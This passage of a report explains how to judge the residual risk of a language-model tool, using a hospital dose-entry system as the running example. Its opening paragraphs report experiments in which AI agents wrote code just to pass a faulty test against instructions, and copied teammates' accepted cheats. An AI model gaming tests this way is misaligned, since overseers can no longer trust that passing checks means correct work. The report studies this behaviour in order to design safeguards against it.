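Separate agents also stop failing independently when they can see each other cheat, as in Vaid's networks. In other experiments, Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agents could report the test but were told not to write code just to pass it. Only 7% of agents working alone broke this rule.

Each agent in a team could open a file showing its teammates' earlier code, with each submission labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

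Early warnings worked better. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, and to two after a second warning. But once the cheat was labelled as accepted in the file, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Starting a new session also helped. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents that had not seen a cheat. An integrator can reduce copied cheating by starting each task in a new session and not showing a checking agent whether other agents accepted the work.

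The choice of model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was visible. Vaid notes that the ranking may depend on the setting, since another study found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages are poor estimates for other kinds of work.

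### Declining to answer

A system can also withhold the outputs that are most likely to be wrong and send those cases to a person. Many designs use a confidence score for this. The score is calibrated if, among all the outputs with a confidence of $c$, a share $c$ is right:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c.$$

If confidence scores are calibrated, about 950 of 1,000 entries with 95% confidence should be correct. But a calibrated score helps with abstention only if it is usually lower for wrong entries than for right ones, and the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested were weak at this.

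Suppose the hospital sends pharmacists the 5% of notes with the lowest confidence, about 10,000 a year. A random 5% would include 5% of the wrong doses. If the confidence scores of right and wrong entries follow bell curves of equal width, a tool that performed like the most accurate agent tested (0.54, where 0.5 is guessing) would catch about 7% of the wrong doses, and one that performed like the best agent on this measure (0.75) would catch about 24%. In both cases, the pharmacists would spend 333 hours a year on the review and miss most of the wrong doses.

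Evidence from outside the model can be a better signal of whether an answer is right. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that answers questions about skin diseases and cites its sources. For 192 questions, three physicians judged whether any cited source supported the answer. By majority vote, 154 answers had support, and 93% of these were right, compared with 66% of the other 38.

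Withholding those 38 answers would have stopped 13 of the system's 24 errors, along with 25 correct answers. That is a useful trade-off, but here it relied on physicians reading the sources. The system would still have given the other 11 wrong answers, which seemed to have support.

### People who check the output

Most of these designs send difficult cases to a person, but people who check a machine's output are prone to automation bias, a tendency to accept an automated recommendation and overlook evidence against it.

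Training doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases. This group scored 73.3% on average, while the group with error-free suggestions scored 84.9%. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the first group scored only about 62% on the cases with errors. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed suggestions were worse than none.

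Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting a wrong suggestion. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Most products that hospitals buy should be wrong far less often, but this might make reviewers less alert. For example, a pharmacist who checks a tool with one error in 1,000 entries will typically see hundreds of correct entries in a row.

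A reviewer's success also depends on the kind of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers wrote the errors by hand to resemble those that language models make. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of values from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required applying a rule about which emissions to count.

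Offering a bonus to the most accurate participants made no clear difference. Participants who had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure made fewer corrections, which suggests that rejecting an output should take no more effort than accepting it. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. (These were paid online participants, not professionals checking their own work.)

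Supporting evidence can mislead reviewers as well as help them. Chanda and colleagues also asked 46 physicians to answer questions before and after seeing the system's answer and sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong. When the system was wrong and its sources didn't seem to support its answer, physicians who had been right kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When a source did seem to support the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, but the difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

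People can also give an AI's answer too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated the AI's information as independent of their own. If a radiologist's judgment and an AI's prediction are both based on the same shadow in an image, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

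Human review works well in some settings. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in dictated notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and a dressing the patient had never received. Of the six physicians who used the draft, five removed the false entry and the least experienced left it in. An audit also found six omissions in the drafts, but the physicians often omitted the same items from notes they wrote themselves.

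Primary care doctors often missed errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* gave 20 doctors 18 patient messages with draft replies, four of which contained errors. Epocrates reports that the doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and that three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

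Physicians in the emergency department could compare the draft with what they knew about the patient's treatment, while a doctor answering a message may have to look something up to find the error. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce overreliance when checking an answer is easier than working it out. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and no such bias in four others. The evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs.

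Reviewers also rely less on the AI if they make their own decision before seeing its answer. This works like a second check, but it saves no time because the reviewer does the whole task, so it best suits the most dangerous cases or a random sample.

An integrator can test its human reviewers with planted errors, as it can test an automated judge, as long as the system removes any errors they miss before the output takes effect. The choice of errors matters here too, since the participants in Beck and colleagues' study would score far better if tested with swapped digits than with misapplied rules.

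## How should an integrator judge the remaining risk?

An integrator that has added checks, a fallback and human reviewers still has to decide whether few enough errors get through. It first defines what the system does, looks for ways the system could cause harm, and sets a tolerable rate for errors that get through. It then tests the model and each safeguard, combines the results, and compares them with the tolerable rate. If it goes ahead, it keeps measuring. It has to set the tolerable rate before testing, because a hospital that already knows its tool lets 24 wrong doses a year through will be tempted to decide that 24 is acceptable.

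### Defining the function

The hospital might define the tool's function as entering doses of common tablets from typed notes on the general wards. This would exclude scanned notes, insulin and children's doses, which the software would send to a pharmacist. The definition should also record the model snapshot, the instructions, the settings and the safeguards, because test results apply only to that combination.

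A test can easily cover a different setup from the one in use. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rate 292 summaries that GPT-4o had written inside a Dutch hospital's records system. The clinicians rated unedited summaries, but in routine use physicians have to review and edit each draft. The ratings are therefore good evidence about the model's output but much weaker evidence about the summaries that patients' doctors receive.

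### Finding hazards

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that grew out of Leveson's work, starts from the harm and works backwards. The *STPA Handbook* divides it into four steps. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Next, they draw a control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback they receive. They then look for commands that could be unsafe, and finally for reasons why someone or something might give them.

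In this method, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions. For the hospital, the loss is an injured patient, and one hazard is that an active order differs from what the prescriber intended. "The model hallucinates" is one possible cause of this hazard, and an analysis that started with it would probably miss the other causes. In the control structure, the prescriber writes the note, the tool turns it into an order, and the pharmacist can stop the order.

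A command can be unsafe in four ways, shown here for the tool's command to order a drug.

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The tool skips the last of nine drugs |
| Given when it causes harm | The tool orders a drug that the doctor has stopped |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The tool reads a draft before the doctor corrects it |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | A seven-day course of antibiotics stays active for a month |

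Suppose the tool reads a draft in which the doctor has typed 50 mg by mistake. The doctor corrects it to 5 mg a minute later, but the order for 50 mg is already in the system. The tool copied the dose correctly, so a test of its accuracy would count this as a success. A pharmacist who compares the order with a printout of the draft would also find that they match. The analysis leads to a constraint that engineers can build and test. The tool must not order anything until the doctor has signed the note, and any later change to the note must suspend the order.

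People's behaviour belongs in the same analysis. After some months with the tool, doctors may start writing "usual dose" because the tool seems to handle it, and the pharmacist may assume that somebody else has looked up the dose. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) lists both excessive reliance on the AI and unjustified distrust of it as hazards. By the handbook's definition these are causes, because they describe a person and not the state of the system. The distinction matters because an engineer can't test the constraint that a clinician "must not rely too heavily" on a system, but can test whether wrong orders get past the pharmacist.

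Hagiwara and colleagues excluded failures of the AI itself, so the hospital would need to look at the software around the model too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model for safety analysis. The tool's hazards include an unlogged request to the model, results attributed to different model versions without anyone noticing, and instructions that change between runs. All of these could happen in the hospital, and the first would leave an investigator with no record of the request after a wrong dose.

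The people who do the work should take part in the analysis. For *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, a team of physicists and treatment planners began the analysis before their clinic treated its first patient with the new system, asked doctors and therapists for their concerns, and continued through the first year of treatment. A language model is a poor substitute for such a team. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA by themselves and found weaknesses in both analyses. Newer models may do better, but they would still lack local knowledge, such as the fact that doctors on one ward routinely save drafts before lunch.

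### Setting a tolerable rate

Suppose the hospital decides to tolerate two wrong doses a year that reach patients because of the tool. The hospital's board can set this number, with advice from doctors, pharmacists and patients, and within any limits that the law or a regulator imposes. Neither the supplier nor the team that wants to launch the tool should choose it, because both benefit from a high number.

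With a single number, all wrong doses count equally. The board could set a much lower limit for drugs such as methotrexate, where one mistake can kill, or exclude them from the tool altogether.

### Testing on real notes

Suppose the hospital tests the system on a random sample of 3,000 notes, checks the results against correct doses that two pharmacists have agreed on, and finds no dangerous errors. By the rule of three, it can then claim with about 95% confidence that dangerous errors occur in at most one in 1,000 notes.

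Comparing the tool's output with the orders that staff entered at the time would take less work, but those orders contain mistakes too. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* describes a model that extracted data from the notes of radiotherapy patients. In the test data, its output differed from a specific recorded value in 8.6% of cases. A manual review then found that about 7.5% of the routine data was wrong. The hospital could not measure an error rate near one in 1,000 using reference data with that many errors.

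The sample must be made up of notes, not the tool's entries, or the test will miss omissions. *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records* shows how much harder omissions are to measure. A model picked out 100 passages as showing that a patient had stopped a diabetes drug, and 93 were right, which gives an interval of 86% to 97%. To check for omissions, the researchers read 100 documents in which the model had found no reason for stopping. They found no case with both a reason and the right drug, and concluded that they couldn't estimate the miss rate accurately. With a looser definition, they estimated that the model found 91% of the reasons, but the true figure could have been from 65% to 100%.

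### Giving each safeguard the credit it has earned

The hospital's tool has two safeguards at first. A range check blocks implausible doses, and a pharmacist reviews every order before the ward acts on it. The hospital needs to know what share of the tool's wrong doses the range check misses, and what share of those the pharmacist then misses, rather than a figure for errors in general.

Overall results can differ greatly from results for one type of error. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025), six pharmacists reviewed invented patient cases with 91 planted prescribing problems. Working alone, they found 46% of the problems. With suggestions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, they found 61%. But the share of inappropriate doses they found fell from 52% to 43%. The difference in overall accuracy was not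 statistically significant, so neither change is certain. Still, a hospital that relied on the overall figures could conclude that the AI helped pharmacists catch more wrong doses when they may have caught fewer.

Reviewers in experiments also tend to see far more errors than they would at work. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) used an AI that recognised 98.5% of pills correctly, but selected images on which it was right only 79% of the time so that the pharmacists would see enough mistakes. In a hospital, a pharmacist might see one wrong dose in 2,500 orders. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains that people become less vigilant during long, repetitive tasks. Such experiments therefore probably overstate how well reviewers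 catch errors at work.

The hospital can get a more realistic figure by planting one wrong dose in every 1,000 live orders and removing any that the pharmacist passes. That gives 200 trials a year under ordinary conditions. A miss rate of 30% would not be surprising. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) cites error rates of 16.4% to 30% for human inspection in other fields.

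### Adding up

With invented figures for the hospital, suppose that its tests support at most one dangerous error in 1,000 notes, that the range check misses 40% of these errors, and that the pharmacist misses 30% of the rest. The number of wrong doses that reach patients each year is then at most

$$200{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 = 24,$$

which is twelve times the target.

The hospital could add a program that compares each order with the last dose the patient received on the ward, a record that the tool is never given. If the program misses 5% of the remaining errors, 1.2 wrong doses a year reach patients and the tool meets the target. A second language model that reads the same note might be easier to install, but if it misreads many of the same abbreviations and misses 30% of the remaining errors, 7.2 wrong doses a year reach patients.

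| Stage | Share of errors missed | Wrong doses left per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | | 200 |
| Range check | 40% | 80 |
| Pharmacist | 30% | 24 |
| Then either: comparison with ward records | 5% | 1.2 |
| Or: second language model | 30% | 7.2 |

The program's 5% miss rate needs its own evidence. Showing it with 95% confidence requires the program to catch all of about 60 wrong doses that the range check and the pharmacist both missed. Real errors of this kind occur at most 24 times a year, so the hospital would have to plant most of the 60, and the planted errors should resemble the tool's real mistakes.

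Another way to meet the target is to show that the tool itself is better than one error in 1,000. With only the range check and the pharmacist, two wrong doses a year correspond to a tool that makes

$$\frac{2}{200{,}000 \times 0.4 \times 0.3} = \frac{1}{12{,}000}$$

dangerous errors per note. To support that claim, the hospital needs about 36,000 test notes without a dangerous error. Checking them at two minutes each takes 1,200 hours, or $72,000 at $60 an hour. Even a tool that makes a dangerous error in only one of 50,000 notes would fail this test about half the time.

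The hospital can't attach 95% confidence to the figure of 1.2, because it is the product of four estimates. If each has a 5% chance of being too optimistic, the chance that at least one of them is too optimistic could be as high as 20%. Testing each at 98.75% confidence would limit that chance to at most 5%, but would require larger samples.

The safeguards can also affect one another. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an added layer of automated checks can weaken or even replace clinicians' own efforts to find errors, and more accurate automation makes this worse. If the pharmacist relaxes after the hospital installs the new program and misses 60% of errors instead of 30%, the result is 2.4 a year, which is above the target again. The hospital should therefore remeasure the pharmacist's miss rate once the program is running.

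### What the total leaves out

The calculation covers ordinary notes, today's mix of patients and today's model. An average miss rate doesn't show how often the tool would miss something under attack, so the hospital has to deal with attacks separately, for example by not giving the tool text supplied by patients or outside clinics.

A change in the notes can quickly use up the margin. If notes from a difficult clinic raised the tool's overall rate from 1 to 2.9 dangerous errors per 1,000, the 1.2 would rise to about 3.5, even if the safeguards worked as well as before. A new model could raise or lower the figure, and the integrator couldn't tell which from the old tests.

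The total also excludes harm from late orders. If the tool sends too many notes to pharmacists on a busy evening, a patient may miss a dose even though it was entered correctly.

### Published frameworks

Published frameworks for language models in engineering mostly help an integrator decide how thorough to be. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) assigns each use to one of four risk classes, based on the model's autonomy (four levels, from assistance to full automation) and the impact of a mistake (low, medium or high). A tool that suggests better wording for engineering requirements is low risk because an engineer approves every change. A system that decides for laypeople whether a law applies to them is high risk. The dose-entry tool would also be high risk if nobody read its entries, and would then need thorough validation, a fallback, human oversight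 and an assurance process like a safety case.

This is a quick way to sort a company's projects, but it leaves out information that matters to the hospital. How often people use a system does not affect its class, so a tool that processes 200 notes a year gets the same class as an otherwise identical one that processes 200,000. Adding a pharmacist lowers the tool's autonomy level whether the pharmacist misses 30% of the errors or 90%. Otten and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet offer a way to measure how mature an application is.

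The safety argument by Feakins and colleagues is more demanding because it requires evidence for every claim. They also separate what the model's developer controls from what the integrator controls, which helps the integrator work out whom to ask.

| Approach | What the hospital gets | What it still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Otten and colleagues | A risk class and the precautions that go with it | Any error rate |
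| Feakins and colleagues | A structured argument with its gaps marked | The missing evidence, and other hazards |
| *STPA Handbook* | Unsafe commands, their causes and constraints | How often each occurs |

These approaches work well together. The hospital could use the risk class to decide how much effort to put in, STPA to find out what to test, and a safety argument to present the results, but it can't get the 24 or the 1.2 from any of them.

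### The people the tool would replace

Staff who enter doses by hand also make mistakes, so rejecting the tool wouldn't eliminate wrong doses. General figures are of little help in estimating how many mistakes to expect. Garza and colleagues combined studies from 1978 to 2008 and found an average error rate of 6.57% per item when people extracted data from medical records, but 0.29% when one person typed in data from a form. At one item per note, dose entry would produce about 13,000 errors a year if it is more like the first task, or about 580 if it is more like the second. *Medication reconciliation on discharge in a tertiary care Riyadh Hospital* found 63 unintended discrepancies in the medication of 776 patients at discharge.

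The hospital has to measure its own process the same way it measures the tool. It could run the tool alongside the staff without using the tool's entries. At 548 notes a day, it would collect 36,000 notes in about 66 days. Pharmacists would settle every case where the tool and the staff disagreed, without knowing which entry was the tool's. They would also check a random sample of the cases where the two agreed, since a person and a model can misread the same abbreviation.

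Average scores can hide a difference that matters. In Mehri and colleagues' blind comparison, summaries by physicians and by the model had the same median total score, but both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in only 85.3%. The types of error can also differ. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of records for patients with acute poisoning, GPT-5.1 made 2.31 errors per record and physicians made 1.38. Most of the gap came from omissions, while the physicians' records contained about as many fabrications as the model's.

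Suppose the hospital finds that its staff make three dangerous errors per 1,000 notes, and that 72 wrong doses a year get past the range check and the pharmacist and reach patients. With the tool, 24 would reach patients, which is well above the target but 48 fewer a year. This is the best argument against rejecting a tool merely because it misses a target, and it is strong if the hospital actually measured the 72.

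This result doesn't by itself justify switching to the tool, because most of the benefit in this example comes from the new check against ward records, which the hospital could install now without a language model. The check would also work for orders that people type. If it missed 5% of their errors too, the 72 would fall to 3.6, and the tool's advantage would shrink from 48 wrong doses a year to 2.4.

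New systems also bring new kinds of error. *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates* attributes 34.8% of the prescribing errors on wards with new software to the software itself. Without those errors, the wards would have had 0.83 clinical errors per admission instead of 1.39. So the hospital should count all wrong doses after a launch, not just the kinds it hoped to eliminate.

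### When to refuse

The hospital should not deploy the tool if it would let more wrong doses reach patients than the present process does. It should also refuse if the case depends on a safeguard that nobody has measured, if outsiders can write text that the tool reads and nothing outside the model limits the result, or if an error could kill a patient before anyone could notice it. Some of these problems can be fixed without rejecting the whole tool, for example by not using it for insulin or by withholding notes that contain outside letters.

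The hardest case is when a tool misses the target but makes fewer errors than the staff, and no further check is available. If the board rejects the tool because it would cause more than two wrong doses a year, it keeps a process that causes 72. It would do better to approve the tool for a limited period, tell patients and staff the figures, and keep looking for another safeguard.

### After the launch

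The first weeks of use need the closest attention. *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* compares prescribing for children before and after a hospital replaced paper with software. In the first 70 days, the overall rate of clinical prescribing errors hardly changed, but potential adverse drug events rose by 62%, an increase the hospital would have missed if it had counted only total errors.

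Tracking how many errors pharmacists correct can help the hospital notice a change in the tool's error rate. With the invented figures, pharmacists would catch 56 of the tool's errors a year, or about four every four weeks. Suppose the hospital investigates whenever they catch ten or more in four weeks. This threshold would cause a false alarm about once in six years if the error rate stayed the same, and would be reached in about 83% of four-week periods if the rate tripled. A fall in corrections could mean either that the tool has improved or that the pharmacists have stopped checking. The hospital can find out which by planting errors and seeing whether the pharmacists catch them.

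The hospital can also run the same 500 old notes every night, which costs $10 at two cents each. If two doses usually differ from the previous night's and one night 20 do, the service has probably changed. The hospital would learn this before anyone had worked out which doses were wrong. Other signals to monitor are the share of blocked or empty entries, refusals, response times, and sudden shifts in how often the tool orders a particular dose of a drug.

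Some events should lead to a new assessment even if every signal looks normal:

- a new model or snapshot, or a change to the provider's filters or serving software
- new instructions, settings or tools
- notes from another ward, or a new template for writing them
- a change to the ordering system, the range check or the pharmacists' workload
- a new kind of attack, or an incident that the hazard analysis did not include

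A new assessment can reuse parts of the previous one. If the note template changes, the hospital needs new test notes but may be able to keep its figure for the range check. A new model affects nearly every figure, including the pharmacist's miss rate, because its errors may be easier or harder to spot.

The hospital should decide before the launch when to switch the tool off, and let the pharmacist on duty do it without asking anyone. Reasons would include an unexplained wrong dose that seriously injured a patient, an unexplained jump in errors on the nightly test, and the loss of a safeguard. For example, if the comparison with ward records stops working, the expected number of wrong doses returns to as many as 24 a year, so the ordering system should reject the tool's entries until the comparison is running again.

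### What to get in writing

Parts of this plan depend on facts that only the provider knows. The hospital should ask for the exact snapshot and its earliest retirement date, and for a list of what the provider can change without notice. The hospital should also ask whether a blocked request may go to a different model, how quickly the provider reports known faults, and how long the provider keeps records that could help explain a wrong dose. Finally, the hospital needs written confirmation that the provider permits this medical use.

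A hospital that buys a finished product should ask the vendor the same questions. In the Dutch hospital, the company that supplied the records system chose and maintained the model. The researchers could not replace it, and the wording of its instructions was a trade secret. If a supplier won't answer a question, the hospital should assume the less convenient answer. For example, if the supplier doesn't promise notice of model changes, the hospital has to assume that the model could change on any night, and hold back the morning's orders until the nightly test has finished.
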